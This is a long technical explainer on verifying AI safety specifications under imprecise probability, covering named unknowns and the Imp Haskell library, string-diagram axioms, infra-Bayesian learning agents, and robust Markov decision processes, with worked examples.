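The corner points of the credal set are all rows of the table, so the upper probability of harm is the largest probability of harm in any row. In a Bayesian reading, each p is a prior over the unknowns, and the credal set contains the predictions of all Bayesians who accept the program and disagree only about that prior.

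If the first part of a program uses names A and the next part uses different names B, the whole program uses both sets. For a setting a of the first and b of the second, the probability of the final result y is

```
(t then k)(a, b)(y)  =  Σₓ t(a)(x) · k(x)(b)(y)
```

This resembles the rule for the convex powerset monad, but there the adversary could pick a new distribution for each intermediate result x. Here b stays the same for every x, so the order of the parts makes no difference. In the guessing game, the probability of a right guess is exactly 1/2 whether the guess or the coin comes first.

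A monad whose programs carry labels of this kind is a *graded monad*, and the label is the program's *grade*. The grade of a coin toss is the empty set of names, the grade of `knight(a)` is {a}, and sequencing programs combines their grades.

The parts must have disjoint names, so if two teams have both called an unknown `a`, one of them has to rename theirs before the models are joined. Renaming doesn't change a program's credal set as long as different names stay different, and neither does adding a name that the program never uses. The bounds therefore depend only on which unknowns are shared, and the teams can otherwise choose names freely.

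In a blog post with the same title as the 2024 paper, Owen Lynch explains why sets of distributions alone do not provide this. Given one set for X and another for Y, there are several sensible ways to form a set for the pair, such as assuming independence or leaving the dependence open, but none meets all the conditions for a fully compositional theory. He also finds names natural in practice, since people should write down their unknowns anyway.

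### Two ways to embed ordinary probability

An empty set of names has only one setting, so a program without names has a table with a single row. These programs form a sub-calculus for ordinary probability.

Fixing a setting of the names leaves an ordinary probabilistic program. Two programs with the same names are equal exactly when they give the same distribution in every row of the table. The calculus is therefore ordinary probability with free parameters, and a law of ordinary probability that holds in each row holds for the whole table.

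People who distrust sets of distributions can read a safety proof in this calculus as showing that the probability of harm is at most 10⁻⁴ for every value of the parameters. They may still object that some of those values are absurd, but they can check the proof without accepting a new theory of probability.

This also shows how to adapt Dalrymple's specification. Liell-Cock and Staton note that a program can be seen as a function of two arguments, an element ω of a sample space for chance and a setting ξ of the named unknowns. Dalrymple's single average then becomes a maximum over ξ of an average over ω:

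```
max_{ξ}  E_{ω∼Ω} ( harmed with the AI, given ω and ξ,
                    and not harmed without it, given the same ω and ξ )   ≤   10⁻⁴
```

Both halves use the same ξ, so an AI that does nothing passes even if nobody has a probability for the bystander's decision. The maximum is outside the average, so no unknown in ξ can depend on how the chances in ω turn out.

### Bounds at least as tight as before

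Combining programs by name never gives a larger credal set than combining them with the convex powerset monad. In symbols, if R(f) is f with its names forgotten, so that only a credal set remains for each input, Liell-Cock and Staton prove that

```
R(g after f)  ⊆  R(g) after R(f)
```

In the example, f is a fair coin, and g is a program that receives the coin's result, draws `knight(a)`, and returns red or green after heads and red or blue after tails. Joining the two by name gives the line segment. If a verifier first reduces g to one credal set for heads and another for tails, the reduced form no longer records that both sets come from the same unknown. Joining the reduced versions then gives the quadrilateral.

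The proof compares the ordinary combination with one in which g has a separate copy of its names for every result that f can produce. The version with copies gives exactly the convex powerset answer. Some of its settings assign the same values to every copy, and these reproduce the ordinary combination, so the set from the ordinary combination lies inside the convex powerset answer.

A verifier can therefore forget a component's names and still get a sound bound, though it may be looser. The tighter bound from keeping the names is sound only if the real unknown cannot react, which the theorem cannot establish. The saboteur who watches the inspector does react. In that case, a model with one name gives a probability of 1/2 that the inspector misses the damage, but the true probability is 1.

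### Why no more programs can be equal

A table contains more information than its credal set. The program that returns `a` and the program that returns "not a" have the same credal set, since each gives "true" with a probability anywhere from 0 to 1, but their tables have the rows in opposite order. It might seem better to treat the two programs as equal, and the Birmingham group's question about equality was about this choice.

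Liell-Cock and Staton prove that this cannot work. Consider a larger program that tosses a fair coin, runs one of the two small programs after heads, and reports the value of `a` itself after tails. Then ask how likely it is that the result is either "heads, and the small program returned true" or "tails, and `a` is false":

| Small program | If a is true | If a is false | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
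| returns a | 1/2 | 1/2 | exactly 1/2 |
| returns not a | 0 | 1 | 0 to 1 |

If the two small programs were equal, users could swap them inside the larger program, so a probability of exactly 1/2 would have to equal the interval [0, 1].

The general proof uses the same construction. After tails, the larger program returns the full setting of the names, which labels each row and makes it a separate corner of the credal set. We can then recover the whole table from the credal set by taking the heads part of each corner and doubling it. So if two programs have different tables, some larger program gives them different credal sets. The theory is therefore *maximal*, in the sense that any extra equation would either break one of the two requirements or make different credal sets equal.

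The theorem allows other designs if the designer gives up a requirement. The designer could treat two programs that still have inputs as equal whenever, for each input, some relabelling of the unknowns makes them match. This gives the convex powerset monad, and steps no longer commute. If instead one relabelling has to work for all inputs, steps still commute, but the law for moving a step out of both branches fails. Liell-Cock and Staton think the second option could suit a language for combining models that has no general if-then-else. They leave open how far their results depend on exactly which relabellings they allow.

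### Unknowns that react

An unknown with one name takes the same value however the coins land. To let its value depend on the coins, the modeller gives it a different name for each outcome that can affect it. In the program with two unknowns, the draw is `a` after heads and `b` after tails, as if an adversary chose it after seeing the coin.

Names can describe situations that no order of steps can. For example, suppose two operators work at separate sites and each sees only their own alarm. Each alarm sounds with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and each operator then opens or shuts a valve. Harm occurs if the valves are in the same position, unless both alarms sound, in which case it occurs if they are in different positions.

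If the order of steps determines what each operator knows, the operator who decides last sees both alarms and the other valve. That operator can always bring about harm, so the upper probability is 1. If the unknowns are named instead, each operator has one for "my alarm sounded" and another for "my alarm was silent". The highest probability of harm across the 16 settings of these four names is 3/4, which occurs when both operators always open their valves. This is the correct upper probability for operators who cannot communicate.

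The main drawback is the number of names. An opponent who sees one yes-or-no result after each move has one possible situation before the first move, two before the second and 512 before the tenth. Ten moves therefore need 1,023 names, and each extra name doubles the number of rows in the table. Fewer names are needed when only the current state matters. The vehicle on the runway has one possible position before its first move, two before its second and three before its third, so six names are enough. But an opponent who remembers everything over many steps is much easier to model with an unnamed choice that can depend on the past.

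### Axioms for diagrams with unknowns

A diagram can be a formal notation rather than just an illustration if the order of steps doesn't matter. Sarkis and Zanasi (2025) developed such a notation in *String Diagrams for Graded Monoidal Theories, with an Application to Imprecise Probability*, with funding from ARIA's programme. In their diagrams, data enters a box from the left and leaves from the right, and the unknowns enter from below on separate wires.

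Zanasi and others had already published a complete list of equations for ordinary probabilistic circuits, which consist of coins of any bias, copying, discarding and the logical operations "and" and "not". To add unknowns, Sarkis and Zanasi need one new component, which turns an unknown from below into an ordinary bit, and two equations:

```
read an unknown and discard the bit      =   leave the unknown unused
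read two unknowns and swap the bits      =   swap the unknowns and read them
```

The extended list of equations is complete for the version of the theory in which all data consists of bits, meaning that two diagrams have the same table exactly when the equations prove them equal. A proof checker therefore needs only a few new rules to handle unknowns. Diagrams with no wires from below are exactly the ordinary probabilistic circuits, so the first kind of embedding holds here as well.

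Their language meets the first requirement but not the second. Its if-then-else runs both branches side by side and keeps one result. A step that appears in both branches therefore uses two separate sets of unknowns, and moving it in front of the test would merge them into one. To share an unknown, a programmer must read it beforehand and pass the value to both branches. Sarkis and Zanasi suggest a richer kind of diagram as a possible remedy.

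They also add conditioning, which weakens the first requirement. An observation can no longer be dropped just because nothing uses its result, since it still rules out some runs. Steps can still be reordered.

### The Haskell language Imp

Liell-Cock and Staton published Imp, a library of about 1,200 lines of Haskell, in 2026. Its command `flip` tosses a coin of known bias, `knight` draws a named unknown, and `observe` conditions on evidence. The program for Ellsberg's urn has the type `Imp '["split"] Ball`, which means that it returns a ball and lists one unknown, "split".

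The compiler merges these lists when a programmer joins two programs and rejects the result if a name appears in both. Liell-Cock and Staton chose this rule because a programmer who draws the same name twice in a row might want either the same value again or a new draw from the same urn. Separate branches of a test can share a name, since only one runs. To use a component twice with separate unknowns, the programmer calls `tag`, which adds a prefix to the component's names. In one example, a robot's movement depends on unknowns "f" and "b", and two tagged moves depend on "move1.f", "move1.b", "move2.f" and "move2.b". If the library added these prefixes automatically, it might separate unknowns that a programmer had deliberately shared between branches.

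The rule about duplicates matters for the comparison with doing nothing, because that specification runs the world model twice. If the world model draws the bystander's decision itself, the two runs use the same name and the compiler reports an error. Tagging the runs would satisfy the compiler but bring back the useless upper probability of 1. The correct repair is to draw the decision once and pass it to both runs:

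```
decision ← knight @"bystander"
let withAI    = world controller decision
let withoutAI = world doNothing  decision
return (harmed withAI && not (harmed withoutAI))
```

Any coin tosses in the world model need the same treatment, and here the compiler gives no help, since coins have no names.

A name also stands for a single draw, so it cannot represent an unknown probability that governs many draws. If a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice, the probability of exactly one head is at most 1/2, which it reaches when the coin is fair. If a modeller draws one unknown and uses its value for both tosses, the tosses always match and the model gives 0, which is not a sound upper bound. Two separate names give an upper probability of 1, which is sound but loose, because it allows the bias to change between tosses. Modellers of components with an unknown failure rate face the same choice, and using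 separate names is the safe option.

Imp also has an `interval` command for a coin whose bias lies between two limits. It draws a named unknown to select one of the limits, then tosses a coin with that bias. If a modeller uses one such command for the monitor and another for the shutdown switch, each with limits of 0 and 0.01, the upper probability that both fail is 10⁻⁴. The two coins are separate, so the program implicitly assumes strong independence. To avoid assuming anything about dependence, the modeller could list the five corner points of the wider credal set and use named unknowns to select among them, which raises the bound to 0.01.

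The Monty Hall game shows that an unknown in a program's type need not affect the program's result. Imp's version names the host's choice between two goats `host_bias`, but a contestant who always switches wins with probability 2/3 in both rows of the table. The type still lists `host_bias` because the compiler records which unknowns a program draws without checking whether they affect the result.

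The unknown does matter if the contestant conditions on which door the host opens. Suppose the contestant picks door 1 and the host opens door 3. If the host always opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1, the car must be behind door 2, and switching is certain to win. If the host always opens door 3 when the car is behind door 1, switching wins with probability 1/2. Adding an `observe` for door 3 therefore widens the answer from exactly 2/3 to the interval [1/2, 1]. This is another case of dilation, though switching is still never worse than staying.

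### Loops and continuous quantities

The theory in the 2024 paper covers programs without recursion that have finitely many names and outcomes. The credal sets of these programs have finitely many corners. A loop with no limit on its repetitions can draw any number of unknowns, and its credal set may have infinitely many corners. Liell-Cock and Staton leave such loops to future work. Imp can repeat a step a fixed number of times, so it can describe a robot that makes ten moves, but not one that keeps moving until it succeeds.

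The same problem arises without any loop when a coin of unknown bias is tossed twice. As the bias goes from 0 to 1, the distribution of the two tosses follows a curve. The smallest convex set containing that curve has infinitely many corners, so no finite list of names can give exactly that set.

Continuous quantities such as temperatures and distances are also missing. Liell-Cock and Staton describe them as a further challenge for Imp, and Sarkis and Zanasi hope to combine their diagrams with an existing set of equations for normal distributions. Dalrymple's original request included models based on differential equations, which are well outside what any of these systems can express. For now, someone modeling a car's stopping distance in Imp would have to divide the distances into finitely many bands and prove separately that the rounding never makes the car look safer than it is.

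## Infra-Bayesianism: sets of distributions for agents that learn

In the languages described so far, people write the world model, and it stays fixed while the system runs. An AI system that learns revises its own model as it acts, and its first model may be badly wrong. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing a theory of such learners, *infra-Bayesianism*, since 2020. One of the three monads Dalrymple named comes from this theory.

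### Learners without a true hypothesis

Theorems showing that a Bayesian learner eventually acts well usually assume *realizability*, meaning that the true environment is one of the learner's hypotheses. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, motivates infra-Bayesianism with cases where a learner does not or cannot consider the true environment possible at the start. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, argue that advanced systems will always face this problem. Their reason is that the world contains the learner itself and other systems at least as complex, so no list of hypotheses that a computer can handle will include an exact description of the world.

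Suppose a machine has a fault on every second run, and a learner considers only two hypotheses: that faults occur independently with probability 0.2, or that they occur independently with probability 0.9. Each pair of runs, a success followed by a fault, has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under the first hypothesis and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 under the second. If the learner began with equal weights, after 20 runs it gives the first hypothesis a weight of 99.7 per cent. It then predicts a fault about a fifth of the time, although faults occur half the time, and further pairs of runs increase its confidence in the wrong hypothesis.

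An imprecise hypothesis describes some properties of the environment and leaves the rest open. One example is "no two consecutive runs both have faults", which is true of this machine and implies that at most 10 of any 20 consecutive runs have faults. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Kosoy and Appel (who posts as Diffractor), presents infra-Bayesianism as a way to learn with hypotheses that need not describe the whole world.

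This weakens the realizability assumption without removing it. The list must still contain an informative hypothesis whose claims are true, even if it leaves some things unspecified. "Anything can happen" is always true but guarantees nothing. If every hypothesis on the list is false, an infra-Bayesian guarantee fails just as a Bayesian one does. As a further defence, Ammann wants software that checks at run time whether incoming observations are consistent with the world model.

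### Measures with an added constant

The theory's basic object is an *affine measure*, or a-measure, which has three parts. The first is a probability distribution μ over histories, where a history records everything the agent does and observes. The second is a scale λ ≥ 0, and the third is a constant b ≥ 0. If f gives each history a reward between 0 and 1, the a-measure assigns f the value

```
a(f)  =  λ · E_μ[f]  +  b
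```

An *infradistribution* Ψ is a closed, convex set of a-measures, and the expected value of f is the smallest value that any member gives:

```
lower E(f)  =  min { a(f) : a ∈ Ψ }
```

A reward that is always 0 must have value 0, and a reward that is always 1 must have value 1, which fixes the units. The full definition also adds to the set every a-measure that could never give a lower value than an existing member, which leaves the minimum unchanged. Apart from those additions, a credal set is the special case in which every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

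Aryal and colleagues combine infradistributions in two ways. A classical mixture averages them with weights, as a Bayesian prior does. A Knightian mixture puts their members into one set, so only the worst member counts. A modeller can nest the two, for example by using ordinary weights for a machine's failure rate and no weights for whether somebody has tampered with it. A *policy* is a complete rule for what to do after each history. The agent applies the maximin rule to policies, picking the one with the highest lower expectation.

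### The update rule

The scale and the constant are there to handle updating on evidence. In the earlier dilation example, a person hears whether a fair coin X matches a coin Y, which lands heads with unknown probability q. The person may then bet on X, winning $12 on heads and losing $10 on tails. The best plan is to accept the bet whatever the report, but someone who updates each distribution separately and then reapplies maximin will refuse it.

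Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by keeping a record of the branches that did not happen. Let L be the observed event and g the reward that the agent's plan earns. Each a-measure changes as follows:

```
(λμ, b)   ↦   ( λμ restricted to L ,   b + λ · E_μ[ g, counted only outside L ] )
```

The first part keeps the histories that fit the observation. The second adds to the constant whatever the plan would have earned in the histories the observation ruled out. The agent then rescales the whole set to restore the two conditions on units, which doesn't change how it ranks its options.

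The person starts with $10, which avoids negative numbers. Accepting the bet then leaves $22 or nothing, and refusing leaves $10. Suppose the report is that the coins match. If Y always lands tails, a match means X landed tails, so the remaining half of the probability is all on tails. In the other half, the coins differ, so X would have landed heads and the plan would have earned $22, which adds $11 to the constant. If Y always lands heads, the remaining half is all on heads, and the plan would have earned nothing if the coins had differed.

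| Coin Y | Remaining probability | Constant | Value of accepting | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always tails | 1/2 on tails | $11 | $0 + $11 = $11 | $5 + $11 = $16 |
| always heads | 1/2 on heads | $0 | $11 + $0 = $11 | $5 + $0 = $5 |
| minimum | | | $11 | $5 |

The agent accepts, as planned. Other values of q lie between these two rows, so they don't change either minimum. Without the constants, and after rescaling, the worst case would be $0 for accepting and $10 for refusing.

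The drawback of this consistency is that the updated set no longer describes the agent's evidence about the coin. For any bet that leaves the agent with between $0 and $22, the minimum in the table comes from the row where Y always lands heads, so the agent behaves as if X certainly landed heads. By symmetry, it would do the same after a report that the coins differ. Nobody could read the probability of heads off such a set, or the probability of harm. A monitor that has to judge whether a particular run is dangerous still needs a conditional bound, with all the problems of dilation. The infra-Bayesian update is instead a way to carry on with a plan that was good overall.

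Rewards in branches that did not happen also affect how the agent updates on evidence that has probability zero under some distribution in the set. If the earlier coin, which always lands the same way, first lands heads, the "always tails" distribution has no probability left, only a constant equal to the reward the agent would have earned after tails. If that reward was the maximum of 1, the constant never determines the minimum, and the refuted distribution drops out, as it does under regular extension. If it was 0, every option now has a worst-case value of 0, and the rescaling would divide by zero. The rule then gives no answer, because nothing the agent does now could improve the plan's worst case.

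When the set has a single relevant member, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, who work on decision theory in economics, had published an equivalent rule in 1993, stated in terms of preferences between acts. Kosoy and Appel's main addition was to combine such beliefs with the theory of *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns from rewards how to act.

### Homogeneous ultracontributions

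The object in ARIA's footnote is simpler than a general infradistribution. Kosoy and Appel introduced it in 2021, in a theory of agents that are part of the physical world, but a specification language can use it without adopting that theory. A *contribution* θ is their name for a subdistribution, whose weights add up to at most 1. A *homogeneous ultracontribution* Θ is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every version of its members with some weight removed. For a loss f, which is high when things go badly, its expected value is a maximum:

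```
Θ(f)  =  max { Σₓ θ(x) · f(x)  :  θ ∈ Θ }
```

Any credal set becomes an ultracontribution if one adds all the contributions below its members. The original set can be recovered by keeping only the members whose weights add up to 1. But some ultracontributions do not come from a credal set. Suppose one contribution puts weight 1 on a leak, another puts weight 1/2 on a fire and none on anything else, and Θ contains their mixtures and everything below them. The upper weights are 1 for a leak and 1/2 for a fire. If a leak has a loss of 0.5 and a fire has a loss of 1, the expected loss under Θ is 0.5. The largest credal set with the same upper probabilities has an expected loss of 0.75, because it includes the distribution that gives each accident probability 1/2.

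Missing weight counts as zero loss. In terms of rewards, a contribution with total weight λ corresponds to an a-measure with scale λ and constant 1 − λ, as if the missing cases earned the maximum reward. This can mislead a safety modeller when missing weight stands for runs that never finish, as in the C↓ monad. A controller that hangs while a boiler overheats then looks harmless, unless the model records hanging as an outcome with its own loss.

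Steps combine as in the convex powerset monad, so their order matters here too. Kosoy and Appel's definition covers finite sets of outcomes. Dalrymple asked whether a version that uses measures instead of weights could work for systems that mix continuous motion with random jumps.

### What the learner is compared with

Learning theorists measure success by *regret*, the gap between the reward a learner gets and the reward it would have gotten by following a benchmark strategy. In a common test case, the *multi-armed bandit*, a learner repeatedly picks one of several arms, each with its own unknown distribution of rewards. The usual benchmark is to always pick the arm with the highest average reward.

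Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm a fixed but unknown credal set instead. In each round the learner picks an arm, and an adversary then picks any distribution from that arm's set. The learner knows a class of hypotheses about which arm has which set, and one of these hypotheses must be true. The standard is the value of this game, meaning the best average reward that a player who knew the sets could guarantee:

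```
regret after T rounds  =  T · max_arm min_{p ∈ K(arm)} E_p[reward]  −  expected total reward
```

A hypothetical example shows how an agent can learn against an adversary. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under one hypothesis, arm 1 gives an average reward of at least 0.5 per round and arm 2 at least 0.2. Under the other, these figures are swapped. The value of the game is 0.5 either way. The learner starts with arm 1 and switches permanently to arm 2 if its total reward ever falls more than 2√T below what it would have earned at 0.5 per round, where T is the total number of rounds. If arm 2 is better, the learner falls at most about 2√T short before it switches. If arm 1 is better, the probability that bad luck makes it switch by mistake is at most about 1 in 3,000. The regret is therefore at most about 200 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.02 per round, and about 0.002 per round over a million rounds.

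The learner may never find out which hypothesis is true. If arm 1 yields 0.6 forever, both hypotheses remain possible, but the learner already gets more than the value of the game.

Kosoy proves an upper bound on regret for certain classes of hypotheses that loosely resemble linear bandits, where an arm's average reward depends linearly on its known features. Kosoy also gives an algorithm that achieves this bound and, for some special cases, lower bounds that no algorithm can beat. A more general theorem in the programme applies to any countable class of hypotheses that some policy can learn, meaning that the policy's regret under each hypothesis vanishes as the agent gives more weight to the distant future. The theorem shows that any policy that is optimal for a prior with positive weight on every hypothesis also learns the class. This prior assigns weights to the hypotheses but not to the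 unknowns within each one.

An agent's regret depends on the standard it is compared with. Aryal and colleagues test an agent on two arms that each give a reward of 1 with some probability, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. An unknown mechanism resets the probabilities every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. If the mechanism always sets the first arm to 0.7 and the second to 0.4, the agent has no regret by Kosoy's standard. Aryal and colleagues instead compare it with the best policy for the true environment, against which it loses 0.3 every round, so their regret bounds grow in proportion to time.

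Always pulling the first arm could lose as much as 0.5 per round, so the infra-Bayesian choice has the better worst case. But the Bayesian agents in this comparison are certain of one corner of the allowed range, and Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

### Unknowns that depend on the agent's policy

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis assigns a credal set to each policy, so the unknowns can depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. For example, a human driver who has learned an autonomous car's policy may pull out in front of it because it would brake. In noDice, an unknown can depend only on earlier results.

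Aryal and colleagues test this with Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle about prediction. A transparent box holds $1, and an opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is better when α is above 0.55, and their agent switches to it at that point. The result shows that the theory can express how an outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice. A verifier would need this to model people who adapt to a system's known habits. But they gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the result doesn't show that an agent can discover the dependence from experience.

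### The price of worst-case values

A more demanding experiment by Aryal and colleagues has two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, in an unknown order. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm also occasionally gives a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary weights to the order of the arms but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

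| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian with the right prior in risky worlds, and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds it has about 100 times the regret, because it keeps pulling the weaker arm. Since it avoids the better arm, it never gathers the evidence that the arm is safe, and so it stays cautious.

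Such caution lowers expected regret when more than 4 per cent of worlds are risky. Pulling the weaker arm adds 0.4 regret per round in a safe world, while pulling the trap adds an average of 9.6 per round in a risky one, and the two balance at that share. Engineers who can show that the share is below 4 per cent should put that in the model and use the better arm. If they can't, the weaker arm adds some regret but protects against a prior that might be wrong. Worst-case values are too cautious mainly when the modeller leaves out information that the evidence would support.

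### Harm while learning

For a safety specification, the more serious difficulty is that low regret doesn't imply a low probability of harm. In the mostly risky setting, the infra-Bayesian agent still had a catastrophe in 4 per cent of runs, which is 400 times the limit of 10⁻⁴ in Dalrymple's formula. No algorithm could have met that limit. The regret figures correspond to a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each time the agent pulls the trap, and the two arms look the same at first, so the first pull in a risky world has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. An agent can stay within the limit only if it may decline to act or already knows a safe action.

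The reward can itself represent safety. If a whole run earns 0 when someone comes to harm and 1 otherwise, a policy's lower expectation is 1 minus the upper probability of harm. A policy with a value of at least 0.9999 therefore keeps the probability of harm within the 10⁻⁴ limit under every distribution in the set. This guarantee requires someone to prove the policy safe before it runs. A regret bound is not enough, because it allows a shortfall in reward while the agent learns which hypothesis is true. Suppose that each harmful round earns 0 and each harmless one earns 1. With the simple rule for switching arms, the permitted shortfall takes 400 million rounds to fall to an average of 10⁻⁴ per round, and by then the bound allows up to 40,000 extra harmful rounds. Better statistical tests for rare events would reduce these numbers, but the agent would still be learning from harm that had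 already happened.

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider how to estimate, in each context, a bound on the probability of violating a given safety specification. A designer could use such a bound to block dangerous actions by any learner, including an infra-Bayesian one. Regret would then measure how well the learner does with the remaining actions.

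### Computing with infradistributions

The update rule is linear, so it maps the corner points of a set to the corner points of the updated set, and a program only has to store and update those points. Aryal and colleagues use this in what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. Because the rounds in their bandit problems are independent, the program can also replace each arm's history with two counts. For ten pulls of an arm, it then has to distinguish only 11 possible numbers of rewards instead of 1,024 possible sequences.

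Most environments do not allow this shortcut, because earlier actions change the situation the agent faces later. A plan must then cover every situation that could arise, and the number of situations grows as quickly as the number of names needed for an opponent who remembers everything. With two actions and two possible observations per round, three rounds allow 128 plans. The added constant makes it harder to ignore the unused parts of a plan, because the constant depends on what the agent would have earned in them. Aryal and colleagues list continuous states, large classes of hypotheses and approximation by neural networks as open problems, and decisions over several steps as future work.

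## What verification costs and what it assumes about the unknowns

"The device succeeds with probability between 0.3 and 0.9" can mean that the device has one fixed but unknown success probability, or that its probability may change from one use to the next. A verifier has to assume which is meant, and the assumption can decide whether a system passes. It also affects how much computation the check takes. Giving an imaginary adversary the most freedom to choose the probabilities often requires the least computation.

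### A device with two tries

Suppose the device opens a gate in two stages, with one try at each, and harm occurs if exactly one try succeeds, because that leaves the gate half open. If the tries are independent and have the same success probability p, the probability of harm is 2p(1 − p). Its largest value is 0.5, which it reaches at p = 0.5, well inside the interval. If the tries have separate probabilities p₁ and p₂, the probability of harm is

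```
p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂
```

and it reaches 0.66 when one probability is 0.3 and the other is 0.9.

An adversary who sees the first result can make harm more likely. After a success, it needs a failure, so it sets the second probability to 0.3. After a failure, it needs a success, so it sets the second probability to 0.9. If the first probability is 0.3, the probability of harm is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.84.

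| What the success probability may depend on | Upper probability of harm | Result with a limit of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing: both tries share one value | 0.5 | passes |
| which try it is | 0.66 | fails |
| which try it is and how the first one went | 0.84 | fails |

In the first row, checking only the two ends of the interval gives an unsound bound. A verifier that did this would get 0.42 at p = 0.3 and 0.18 at p = 0.9, and would report 0.42, but the true maximum is 0.5. Using one named unknown for both tries in Imp leads to the same mistake. Checking the ends is enough in the second row, where the formula is linear in p₁ and in p₂ separately, but not in the first, where the shared p is squared.

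Engineers have to choose the row by thinking about the device. A flaw in a hinge's casting would affect both tries equally. The weather might change between tries, regardless of what the device does. A motor that heats up when a try succeeds makes the second probability depend on the first result, and a human operator might have the same effect. Each row allows everything that the rows above it allow, so a verifier that uses the last row is safe in all three cases, but it will also reject some devices that should pass.

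### Interval Markov decision processes

Most verification tools for imprecise probabilities use models that correspond to the last row. An *interval Markov decision process* has a finite set of states, each with a set of available actions. For every action in a state and every possible next state, it gives an interval for the probability of moving there. *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026) defines the possible distributions over next states as all those that respect every interval. The controller chooses the action, and an adversary, conventionally called "nature", chooses the distribution.

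More general sets of distributions give a *robust Markov decision process*. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, survey these models and the standard way to solve them, *robust value iteration*. They describe it for rewards, and for harm the minimum and maximum change places. Each state s gets a number V(s), initially 1 if harm has occurred in that state and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then repeatedly updates the harmless states:

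```
new V(s)  =  min over actions a   max over p in P(s, a)   Σ p(s′) · V(s′)
```

Here P(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state after action a in state s. After n rounds, V(s) is the worst-case probability of harm within n steps under the best controller. To verify an existing controller, one replaces the minimum over actions with the action that controller takes in each state.

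The maximum inside the formula is easy to find when the set consists of intervals. Suppose a pump in normal operation can finish its job safely, enter a degraded mode or cause harm. At some point in the calculation, these next states have harm values of 0, 0.2 and 1.

| Next state | Harm value | Probability interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| finished safely | 0 | [0.7, 0.9] | 0.7 | 0.9 |
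| degraded | 0.2 | [0.05, 0.2] | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| harm | 1 | [0.01, 0.1] | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| **expected harm** | | | **0.14** | **0.028** |

The worst-case calculation starts with the lower end of each interval. These add up to 0.76, which leaves 0.24 to assign. The most harmful state receives 0.09, which brings it to its upper end, and the degraded mode receives the remaining 0.15. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.14. The best-case calculation assigns the 0.24 in the opposite order, starting with the least harmful state. Multiplying each harm value by the lower end of its interval would give 0.02, which no distribution in the set achieves.

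Intervals therefore add little work to each update beyond sorting the next states by harm value. Suilen and colleagues give a similar procedure for sets that contain every distribution within distance d of a central one, where distance is the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. The procedure moves up to d/2 of probability from the least harmful states to the most harmful one. If the pump's central distribution is (0.8, 0.15, 0.05) and d is 0.1, expected harm rises from 0.08 to 0.13.

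An interval model of the two-try device needs separate states for "the first try succeeded" and "the first try failed" to record whether exactly one try succeeded. The success probability can differ between these states because the model has no constraint that one number governs both tries. The tool therefore reports 0.84.

Assumptions about the unknowns matter when comparing tools. Liell-Cock and Staton encode what they call an interval Markov decision process in Imp. A robot starts at the first of three points, and each move takes it to the next point with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. They give each move its own named unknown, so the probability that the robot is at the middle point after two moves is at most 0.48. The usual interval model gives a maximum of 0.6, because it lets the second move's probability be 0.6 if the first move succeeded and 0.9 if it failed. To get the same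 maximum in Imp, a programmer would have to name the unknowns by position as well as by move.

### Rectangularity

Robust value iteration works one state at a time, which is valid only if the values chosen for the unknown probabilities in one state don't restrict the values in other states. Researchers call this property *rectangularity*. In an *(s, a)-rectangular* model, the values can be chosen independently for every state-action pair. In an *s-rectangular* model, they can be chosen independently for each state, but actions within a state can share an unknown. A model of the gate with one shared p is neither, because the same p applies in the states before the first try, after a success and after a failure.

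Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, distinguished *static* uncertainty, where nature must repeat its earlier choice when the system returns to a state, from *dynamic* uncertainty, where it can choose again. Suilen and colleagues report Iyengar's finding that the two give the same worst-case value in (s, a)-rectangular models when neither the controller's choices nor nature's depend on the past. Without a deadline, nature faces the same problem each time the system visits a state, so the same choice is worst on every visit.

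The result covers repeated visits to one state, but not an unknown that several states share. It can also fail when there is a deadline. For example, if the robot's success probability at each point must stay the same for both moves, the robot is at the middle point after two moves with probability at most 0.49. If nature can choose again, the maximum is 0.6. Suilen and colleagues add that whether nature can choose again can matter when the controller cannot see the full state, even in (s, a)-rectangular models. An AI system that observes the world through sensors usually cannot see the full state.

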